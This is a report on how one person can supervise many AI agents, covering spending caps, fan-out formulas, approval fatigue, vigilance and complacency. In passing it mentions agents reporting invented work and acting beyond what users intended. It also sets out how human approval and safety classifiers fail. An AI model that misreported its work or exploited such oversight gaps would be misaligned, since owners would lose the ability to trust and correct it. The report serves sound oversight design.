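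I think this objection is weaker than it looks for harms that involve money or goods. The owner has to foresee the kind of harm, but not its cause. Andon Labs' rule that a person makes every purchase stopped the order for $5 MacBooks without anyone needing to foresee the trick behind it. A working limit on Knight's account would have stopped the trades whatever had caused them. An owner can go through the ways money, goods and data leave the business and put a limit on each.

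The objection is much stronger for harms that the shopkeeper can't count. The voicemail firing HurumoAI's intern cost almost nothing and would have passed any cap or rate limit. She can limit how many emails an agent sends in an hour, but that does little to stop one of them from insulting a customer or promising something the shop can't deliver. She could require approval for every email, but then she would have to read them all.

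Tight limits also stop useful work. Reid and colleagues describe this problem in larger organisations, where a risk assessor has to approve a system before anyone uses it. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might do, so many such systems never get beyond the experimental stage. The usual way to get approval is to restrict the agent's actions until an ordinary risk assessment can cover them. That can work well, but it leaves the agent with narrow, procedural tasks that simpler software might have handled.

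An owner whose limits keep getting in the way will loosen them, and sometimes she should. If the refund cap blocks legitimate claims every Saturday, it is too low. But she notices the problems with a tight limit every week and the problems with a loose one only when something goes wrong, so it helps to compare the limit with normal activity. Merrill's limit of 5 million shares was more than 60 times the stock's daily trading volume. If the shop's busiest day last year had $600 of refunds, a $1,000 cap leaves some room, but a $50,000 cap hardly limits anything.

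### Budgets and permissions for AI agents

These choices are more urgent now that agents can buy things with little help. Since April 2026, an agent has been able to open an account with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, buy a domain name and put a website online once a person has accepted the terms and given any necessary permissions. The payment company Stripe supplies a payment token, so the agent never receives the card number (Cloudflare, 2026). By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

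The default spending cap applies to each provider separately. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna says Stripe's service connects to 49 providers, so an agent that reached the default cap with all of them would spend $4,900 a month. Banna announces adjustable caps for each provider and a combined view of the spending, but no combined cap. Agents also start in a development environment, where their mistakes can't affect the live business.

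The details of a cap can matter as much as its amount. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a monthly cap that covers one service in one project. When estimated costs pass the cap, Google blocks new requests but completes and charges for those already in progress, so it advises customers to set the cap a little below the most they can afford. An owner who manually lifts the cap on the 20th has no working cap for the rest of the month unless she also raises the amount. Google also offers an "Alerts only" budget, which sends emails but blocks nothing. People may not act on such emails, as happened with Knight's 97.

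Two users complain that Google's spending caps don't work as described. In the forum thread *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, one reports a bill of €1,006.55 despite a cap of €600. In another thread, *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), the other reports that Google blocked a project after ¥9,089 of spending. Neither complaint is verified, but an owner could test a cap herself by setting it very low for a day.

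Several large providers added or changed such controls in the summer of 2026. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, counts five between June and August. Those from Anthropic and Amazon limit a single session or run, which helps when an agent suddenly spends too much. Those from OpenAI and Google limit a month's bill, which helps when costs build up slowly. OpenAI removed its hard caps for software developers earlier in the year and restored them in July, so an owner should check occasionally that a limit she relies on still exists. Baker mainly complains that no provider's cap covers spending with the others. He writes for Torii, which sells software-management tools and so has an interest in pointing out this gap, but the gap seems real.

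Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity and a defined set of permissions, rather than letting it use its owner's login. They would also cap how many sub-agents can run at once. Automatic rules could handle low-risk, easily reversed actions, while a person reviews those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact. Reid and colleagues note that data on real agent failures is scarce, so it is hard to tell which of these measures prevents the most harm.

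An owner who uses several providers has to set the total cap herself. The simplest way may be a separate bank account that has no overdraft and holds only what she is prepared to lose. Once the money ran out, payments would stop whichever agent made them, although a provider that bills in arrears could still invoice her for more.

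## How many systems one person can supervise

An approval threshold protects a business only if somebody has time to answer the requests it produces. Correcting a price or restarting an agent that has stopped takes the owner's time too. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers asked how many machines one person could keep going at once, and called this number fan-out.

### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich note that an unattended robot eventually reaches the end of its instructions, gets stuck or drifts off course. They define neglect time as how long the user can leave the robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time as how long the user then needs to bring it back to that level.

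A robot therefore goes through a cycle of neglect time plus interaction time, and it needs the user only for the interaction part. Dividing the whole cycle by that part gives the number of robots that would take up all of the user's attention:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each of the shopkeeper's agents runs for 30 minutes before it needs her attention, and she then spends 5 minutes correcting it. Her fan-out is 30/5 + 1 = 7, because she has time to deal with six other agents while one runs. But supervising seven agents would take all her time, leaving none for breaks or for checking whether work that looked finished was any good.

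The number of agents she can supervise depends only on the ratio between the two times. She could supervise 13 if each could run for an hour, or if she could correct each one in two and a half minutes. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a longer neglect time does not always help. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its user can neglect it for longer, but it gets less done. A robot that needs its instructions in formal logic might run on its own for a long time, but its user could spend all the time saved writing the instructions.

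### Waiting

The figure of seven depends on some unlikely assumptions. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list them: requests never overlap, the supervisor is never idle while a system needs her, and she always turns to the right one. When these don't hold, systems have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a paper about drones, added the waiting time to the formula:

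Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each of the shopkeeper's agents waits 5 minutes before she gets to it, her fan-out drops from 7 to 4 (30/(5 + 5) + 1).

Waiting has three sources. *Interaction wait* is the time an agent stands idle while the supervisor works out what to do about it. *Queue wait* builds up when one agent needs her while she is busy with another. The third source is lost situation awareness, meaning she no longer knows what is happening, what it means or what is likely to come next. An agent then waits because she hasn't noticed that it needs her.

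The waiting time in the formula includes only waits caused by the queue and by lost awareness. Interaction time already includes interaction wait, so adding that wait again would count the same 5 minutes twice and give 3 agents instead of 4.

The formula is a little odd because it puts waiting time in the denominator, even though an agent in the queue takes none of the shopkeeper's time. Cummings and Mitchell include it because a waiting vehicle is already performing badly and should be getting attention. They offer the result as a more cautious upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone could control. In the example, the lower number leaves the shopkeeper some slack, because with four agents and a 5-minute wait she is busy for 20 minutes of each 40-minute cycle.

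Cummings and Mitchell also measured the waiting in a simulation. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones on a mission against air defences and had to revise the plan as targets and threats changed. Interaction wait averaged 82 seconds, queue wait 35 seconds, and waiting caused by lost awareness 264 seconds. Lost awareness accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

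Each participant used one of four displays. One display warned of busy periods ahead and suggested how to reschedule. People who had it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they failed to notice drones that needed them. With the most automated display, the system armed and fired by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Even with that display, waiting reduced the estimated fan-out by 36 per cent, and with others it did so by as much as 67 per cent.

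Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain. Everyone had four drones, and the capacity figures come from putting the measured times into the formula, not from adding drones until participants failed.

### Why averages mislead

The 30 and 5 minutes in the shop example are averages, and requests do not arrive at even intervals. If all seven agents call at once, the shopkeeper starts on one immediately, and the last waits 6 × 5 = 30 minutes. The average wait is then 15 minutes.

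That is an extreme case, but ordinary irregularity also causes waiting. Suppose an agent is equally likely to need help at any moment while it is running, and the time she needs to help it varies at random too, with the same averages as before. A standard queueing calculation then gives these results:

| Agents | Share of her time she is busy | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 1.6 minutes |
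| 4 | 53% | 2.7 minutes |
| 5 | 64% | 4.1 minutes |
| 6 | 74% | 5.8 minutes |
| 7 | 81% | 7.9 minutes |

With seven agents, the supervisor is idle for almost a fifth of the day, but the average request still waits longer than it takes to answer, because she can't use the idle minutes from a quiet half hour in a busy one.

In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler of NASA applied the same kind of model to one remote pilot who supervises several air taxis and makes their radio calls. They took call lengths from an earlier experiment with 12 licensed pilots and simulated the rest. With 4 aircraft, the pilot was busy 28 per cent of the time and a call waited 5.8 seconds on average. With 12 aircraft, the pilot was busy 80 per cent of the time and the average wait was 56 seconds, almost ten times as long. Real delays would probably be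 worse, because the simulated pilot switched between aircraft instantly.

Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research which found that people perform worse when they are busy less than 40 per cent or more than 70 per cent of the time. People with too little to do become bored and stop paying attention. In the shop example, a person supervising three to five agents would stay between those limits.

These thresholds are only rough guides. Saephan and Sadler doubt that they carry over to one pilot with many aircraft, and think the best range may depend heavily on the application. A daily average also doesn't show how the work bunches up. In one simulated run with 12 aircraft, the pilot worked for eleven and a half minutes without a break. Among runs with the same number of aircraft, some where the pilot was least busy overall had the longest queues, because the calls came in clusters.

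A NASA working group has suggested that a supervisor's workload depends on the number of exceptions that need a person, rather than the number of aircraft itself. If so, fifty agents that rarely need help could be easier to supervise than five that constantly do, and asking how many agents one person can supervise is only useful for a particular kind of agent doing a particular job.

### Experiments with robots

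The experiments support this, since their results vary widely. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people steer simulated robots through a maze to find ten hidden targets. Some participants in early trials collected their pay without trying very hard, so Olsen and Wood switched to races between eight people, with cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the measured fan-out was the average number moving at once.

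| Type of robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, with scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a way round | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The highest fan-out is about eight times the lowest, even though the task was always to search a maze. Robots that could plan raised fan-out the most, and they raised it more when there were fewer obstacles. For the last column, Olsen and Wood lowered the screen resolution so that the whole maze no longer fitted on the screen. That change alone cut the fan-out of the planning robots by more than a fifth.

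Other studies give a similar spread. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) puts fan-out at 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for those that could not. Cummings and Mitchell, summarizing earlier simulations, report from 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles per person.

Olsen and Wood's formula divides activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time, without the "+1" in the formula above. The two formulas agree if the robot keeps working while its user attends to it, as a car keeps moving while someone steers. If the robot stands still during that time, Olsen and Wood's result is lower by one. In the shop example, the shopkeeper would have seven agents, with six working at any moment while the other waited for her to finish with it.

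Olsen and Wood chose activity time because their first measurements of neglect time were consistently too high. They had put a robot down at a random spot, given it a goal and timed how long it kept making progress, but people didn't leave the robots alone for that long. People redirected a robot early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it with longer ones. Olsen and Wood add that their simulated robots never crashed, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

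*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) argues that neglect time, as used in the older models, mixes up how long a robot can manage by itself with how long the person thinks it can. Goodrich, who helped devise the original formula, is a co-author. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the less accurate the person's estimate of that ability, the further actual fan-out falls below the limit. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out.

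For example, suppose the shopkeeper's pricing agent can work alone for 30 minutes. If she doesn't trust it and checks it every 10 minutes, the simple formula gives a fan-out of 10/5 + 1 = 3, however capable the agent is. If she trusts it too much and returns after an hour, it will have performed badly for half that time. She may therefore gain more from learning how long the agent stays reliable than from buying a better one.

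One person can also supervise more systems by instructing several at once. The shopkeeper could change the refund policy for all 20 refund agents with one message. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a dissertation that extends the same work, Perkins (2025) found that people need to work with agents in groups like this to supervise large numbers of them. However, they see less of what each agent is doing and have less control over it.

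### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its staff help the cars remotely in ambiguous situations. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, far more than in any of the robot experiments above.

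But 43 is not a fan-out, because the 3,000 vehicles include cars that are charging, parked or under repair. Waymo also says that its cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If a moving car averages 15 to 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 to 1,600 cars are moving at a typical moment, or 17 to 23 per assistant. The speed is a guess, and more cars are presumably out on a Friday evening than at four in the morning. The 70 assistants also include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the emergency services, so fewer than 70 are available for ordinary questions.

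The assistants also do less than the supervisors in the experiments. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A car sends a request for information, an assistant replies with advice, and the car's software can use the advice or reject it. This saves a great deal of attention, but it depends on the car detecting that it needs help, because otherwise the assistant may have no reason to look.

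Working out how many cars one person can actually supervise requires knowing how often the cars request help and how long each response takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports on an inquiry into remote assistance at seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. All seven refused to say how often their remote staff intervene.

Without that figure, readers can infer very little from the staffing numbers about how independent the cars are. Suppose each assistant has 20 moving cars and is busy half the time. Each car then requests help about once every 40 minutes if an answer takes a minute, or about every 7 minutes if it takes 10 seconds. Both rates would fit what Waymo has published.

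Waymo disclosed that half of its remote assistants work overseas and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla's remote staff, unlike Waymo's, can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. He is openly critical of the industry, but his report gives a good reason to doubt this claim. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Fan-out doesn't measure such errors, because it counts how many requests a person can answer, whether or not the answers are right.

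### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when many systems need help for the same reason. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

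The cars were programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also sent a request for an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the power cut "created a concentrated spike" in these requests. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the company's admission that slow responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

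As an invented example, suppose 70 assistants serve 700 cars, each car sends one request during an hour, and each answer takes a minute. If the requests are spread across the hour, the assistants are busy for a sixth of it and most cars get an answer at once. If the requests all arrive at the same moment, the last cars wait nine minutes, probably at a junction with other traffic behind them.

The usual queueing models leave this out because they treat requests as independent of each other. That may be accurate enough in an ordinary hour, when one car meeting a double-parked lorry doesn't make another more likely to meet a cone. But during the power cut, a large part of the fleet needed help with the same problem at the same time.

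Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the waiting-time formula, told Insurance Journal that the outage highlighted the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. More assistants would have shortened the queue but might not have been enough. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and an assistant can't help a car that has lost its connection. It adds that in an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of frozen cars could block the way.

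According to an article from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the assistants handle each car as a separate case.

In the end, Waymo used measures that did not require answering requests faster. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports that the company told the whole fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Waymo later began updating the software to give cars more information about regional power cuts. Cars that can detect that the traffic lights are all out for the same reason should need to send fewer requests about individual lights.

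An automated shop could easily have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the payment company's service fails, every agent that takes or refunds money may send the shopkeeper a request within minutes. She needs to be able to answer all of them with one instruction, and the agents need something harmless to do until she does. A refund agent, for example, might tell customers their request has arrived and that refunds will resume the next day.

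### Several AI agents at once

The evidence on how many AI agents one person can supervise is mostly anecdotal. Ben Broca's case is little help because he mostly doesn't watch his customers' agents. At Andon Labs, a whole team could not keep up with reading everything from seven vending machines. Neither account includes how long an agent ran before it needed someone, or how long the person then took to fix the problem.

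Park and colleagues' observations of software developers are better evidence, although they didn't test fan-out. The developers often did something else while an agent ran, so they had spare attention, some of which could presumably have gone to a second agent. How many more they could have added is unknown. There is also little research on supervising large numbers of robots. *Human Factors Issues and Challenges In Research on ‘Many-Agent’ Control Applications* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2021) describes human control of many agents as understudied, especially in real-world settings with 50 or more.

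The robot results may be too optimistic for AI agents, because it is harder to tell when an agent's neglect time is over. A robot in Olsen and Wood's maze stopped when it was stuck. An agent that reports invented work, as HurumoAI's agents did, still looks active, and checking whether the work was done adds to the interaction time.

Switching between agents takes time too. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into deciding which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. Their robots all did the same job, whereas a shopkeeper who goes from a supplier's invoice to an angry customer to a pricing error has to recall a different set of facts each time.

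Slow answers can also create more work, as they did with Andon Labs' refund requests, but much of a shop's work isn't urgent. A question about next month's stock can wait until the evening, whereas a drone over a target needs an answer within seconds. If every request could wait, the queue would hardly matter, and the shopkeeper would be limited only by the total time the requests took. Twenty agents that each needed 10 minutes a day would take up 3 hours and 20 minutes of her day. Her fan-out is therefore likely to be much higher for ordering stock than for live customer chats, and an owner who handles both will want to keep the urgent requests separate.

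An owner can also measure her own fan-out. Olsen and Wood describe a simple but slow way to do this, by adding robots one at a time until the total work done stops rising. They note that adding more after that can reduce the total, because the extra robots still take up attention. A shopkeeper could do the same with agents over a few weeks, as long as she counted only work she had checked. If the shop resolves no more complaints correctly with four agents than with three, her fan-out for complaints is three.

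## Why approving and watching become less careful over time

The shopkeeper's fortieth answer of the day is usually less careful than her first, though the fan-out formula counts them as equal. People read requests less closely after approving a lot of them, and they check a system less often when it has been working well. She may not notice this change, because nearly every request she approves without reading closely turns out to be harmless.

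### Approving one request after another

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people to read requests less carefully as the requests keep coming. The largest measurement of it is Anthropic's study of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several subscription plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier (a second AI model that judges whether an action is dangerous) reviews actions in the user's place. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the experiment behind the change.

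Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run even if approved. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of them.

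Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught about 5 per cent of what the classifier missed, so they were a very weak second check.

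Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because even near the start testers approved more than four in five of these commands. Some may already have had the habit of clicking through such prompts, and others may not have understood what they were reading.

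Permission prompts can be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a script called "setup" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The shopkeeper would have the same difficulty if a request read "Update supplier record" and approving it changed the supplier's bank account.

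*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a request sometimes doesn't contain the information the supervisor needs to judge it. Copying the customer list into a spreadsheet is harmless on its own, and so is sharing a spreadsheet with a supplier, but together they can give the supplier the customer list. She would have to remember the first request to see what was wrong with the second.

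### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and an agent that interrupts less is a better product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so a developer with a real database at stake might read more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment cannot measure whether any one person became less careful over time. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the command was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

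The classifier's 89 per cent also depends on the commands being clearly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up my branches" may not mean to include the shared copies that colleagues use. The article also warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The experiment compares the classifier with people who mostly clicked through, so it gives little evidence of how the classifier would compare with someone who read every line.

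Anthropic's usage data show a similar pattern in real work. Users approve 97 per cent of individual permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and nearly all of these rules effectively allow any command.

A careful reader would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 in 100 were fine, so an approval rate that high does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, so they are willing to refuse something they have read.

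Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are unusual.

Past approvals are a poor guide to what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If the shop's software learned from the shopkeeper's past answers, it might treat requests she approved one evening because she was tired as permission for the rest of the year.

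### What experienced users do

People also change how they supervise as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.)

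Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, the users have moved from in the loop to on the loop. That seems plausible, but simpler explanations could account for part of it. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, so the interruption rate would rise once they stopped approving, even if they paid no more attention. People who reach 750 sessions also probably liked the agent more than those who gave up after ten.

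Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent were made to supply technical context or a correction, but 17 per cent were made because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of steps uninterrupted.

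A user who has switched off approval can interrupt only the actions they notice, so their oversight depends on how well they watch. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s.

### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols seemed to miss more signals as their watch went on. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a laboratory version of their task and described it in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank clock face one step at a time and occasionally jumped two steps. People watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

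Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge relied on it when she wrote that nobody can stay attentive to a display where little happens for much more than half an hour.

The decrement applies to some of the shopkeeper's work more than to the rest. Mackworth's jump was over in a moment, so anyone whose mind had wandered missed it and had no second chance to see it. An X-ray image, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes, stays on the screen until the reader decides to move on. Yesterday's emails also remain available. The decrement is therefore a strong reason not to rely on someone watching a live stream of agent activity, but a weaker reason not to rely on someone reading a log.

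Watching an agent can still help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a study of people overseeing agents that use software through its ordinary screens and buttons. Oversight helped people avoid manipulative web pages, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

### Complacency

The shopkeeper will usually have the agents' activity open in one window while she does other work, such as talking to a supplier or doing the accounts. Automation complacency, which is too little checking of an automated system, occurs when people divide their attention like this.

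The standard experiment is in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. People used a simple flight simulator in which they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. Participants were supposed to catch the faults the system missed. For some people the system's reliability stayed constant. For others it switched every ten minutes between handling about 88 per cent of faults and handling about 56 per cent.

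People with the constant system caught about 33 per cent of the faults it missed, whereas people with the variable system caught about 82 per cent. The gap appeared after only about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, however, participants detected faults very well with either system. People with the constant system missed faults mainly because they had other tasks to attend to and had learned to rely on the automation for this one.

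*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding with AI agents. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In another two an error made the code fail an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two the code was wrong but passed the check, and participants knew the check covered only basic functions.

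Participants caught and fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39 per cent. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. They spent almost 11 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and less than 6 on those where they missed it.

Participants spent a larger share of the time not typing in tasks where they caught the silent error, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. How much an owner clicks in a day is therefore probably a poor measure of her diligence.

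Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other people about their everyday use of AI. One said they "become mindless" after seeing an AI do well. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked.

### Rare faults

The better an agent gets, the rarer its mistakes become, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

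Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it among radiologists and airport security officers, and among drivers watching for hazards. The usual explanation, given in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, so they look at less of the picture. A shopkeeper who has read 90 correct refunds may look only at the customer's name and the amount on the next one.

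Some of these misses may be mistaken button presses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can press "nothing there" out of habit before they have taken in what is on the screen. A delay with an undo button would help with these mistakes, but not with searches that ended too soon.

A better agent can help the business even if the shopkeeper misses a larger share of its faults. Suppose she checks 10,000 pieces of work from each of two agents and misses faults at the same rates as Wolfe's participants. If half of the first agent's work is faulty, she misses 7 per cent of 5,000 faults, or 350. If 1 per cent of the second agent's work is faulty, she misses 30 per cent of 100, or 30. The shop is much better off with the second agent, but it gets less from her checking, and she would be wrong to assume she still catches 93 per cent of the faults.

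### Automation bias

Complacency concerns how often people look, whereas automation bias is the tendency to treat a system's advice as a substitute for looking. This bias leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not point it out, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice although other information contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), again with a simulated flight task. One group of students had only gauges, which were always accurate, and another also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the other group. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges in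 front of them were correct.

An aid can make someone worse at spotting the problems it misses. If the shop's software marks suspicious refunds in red, the shopkeeper may stop reading the unmarked ones. She might catch more of the bad refunds it misses if it marked nothing. She may still catch more bad refunds overall with the software, because it finds many that she would have overlooked.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both problems. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent it, and having two people do the job together did not remove it. They explain that attention is limited and people move it away from whatever seems to need it least, and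 people still have that reason to shift their attention when they are told to concentrate harder.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. Participants who often delegated work to AI agents caught no more silent errors than those who seldom did, but knowledge of the work itself helped. Self-described beginners in the programming language caught 17 per cent of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. An owner who knows the trade may therefore supervise better than one who knows only the agents, but even the advanced programmers missed 43 per cent of the silent errors.

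### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

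The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it reclassified her, it lost the record of where she had been heading. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. It sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact.

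The employee had been looking down towards the centre console for about five seconds and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The board found that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. It named her failure to monitor as the probable cause.

The board also blamed Uber for contributing to the crash, for reasons that resemble the conditions in the experiments above. The employee had driven the same route many times, and the car had nearly always handled it without trouble. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one, leaving that person with duties that two had shared. Managers could have reviewed recordings from a camera facing the driver's seat, but they rarely did. Uber had also switched off the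 manufacturer's emergency braking because it could interfere with the test system.

The crash shows that a company can write "monitor the road at all times" into a job description without making it likely that anyone will, though one crash can't show how often supervisors stop watching. Afterward, Uber went back to two people per car and began monitoring their attention as they drove.

### When checking less is reasonable

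In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki object to much of this research. They argue that it makes sense to check a reliable system rarely, because checking it takes attention away from other tasks. People are complacent only if they check less often than the best rate, which depends on how often the system fails and how serious a missed failure would be. Experimenters therefore need to work out that rate before they can call anyone complacent.

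Missed faults do not prove carelessness either. Suppose the best rate for checking the pricing agent is once an hour, and its faults last ten minutes before they correct themselves. A shopkeeper who checks exactly once an hour will see only one fault in six. That would count as an 83 per cent miss rate in an experiment, even though she is doing her job perfectly.

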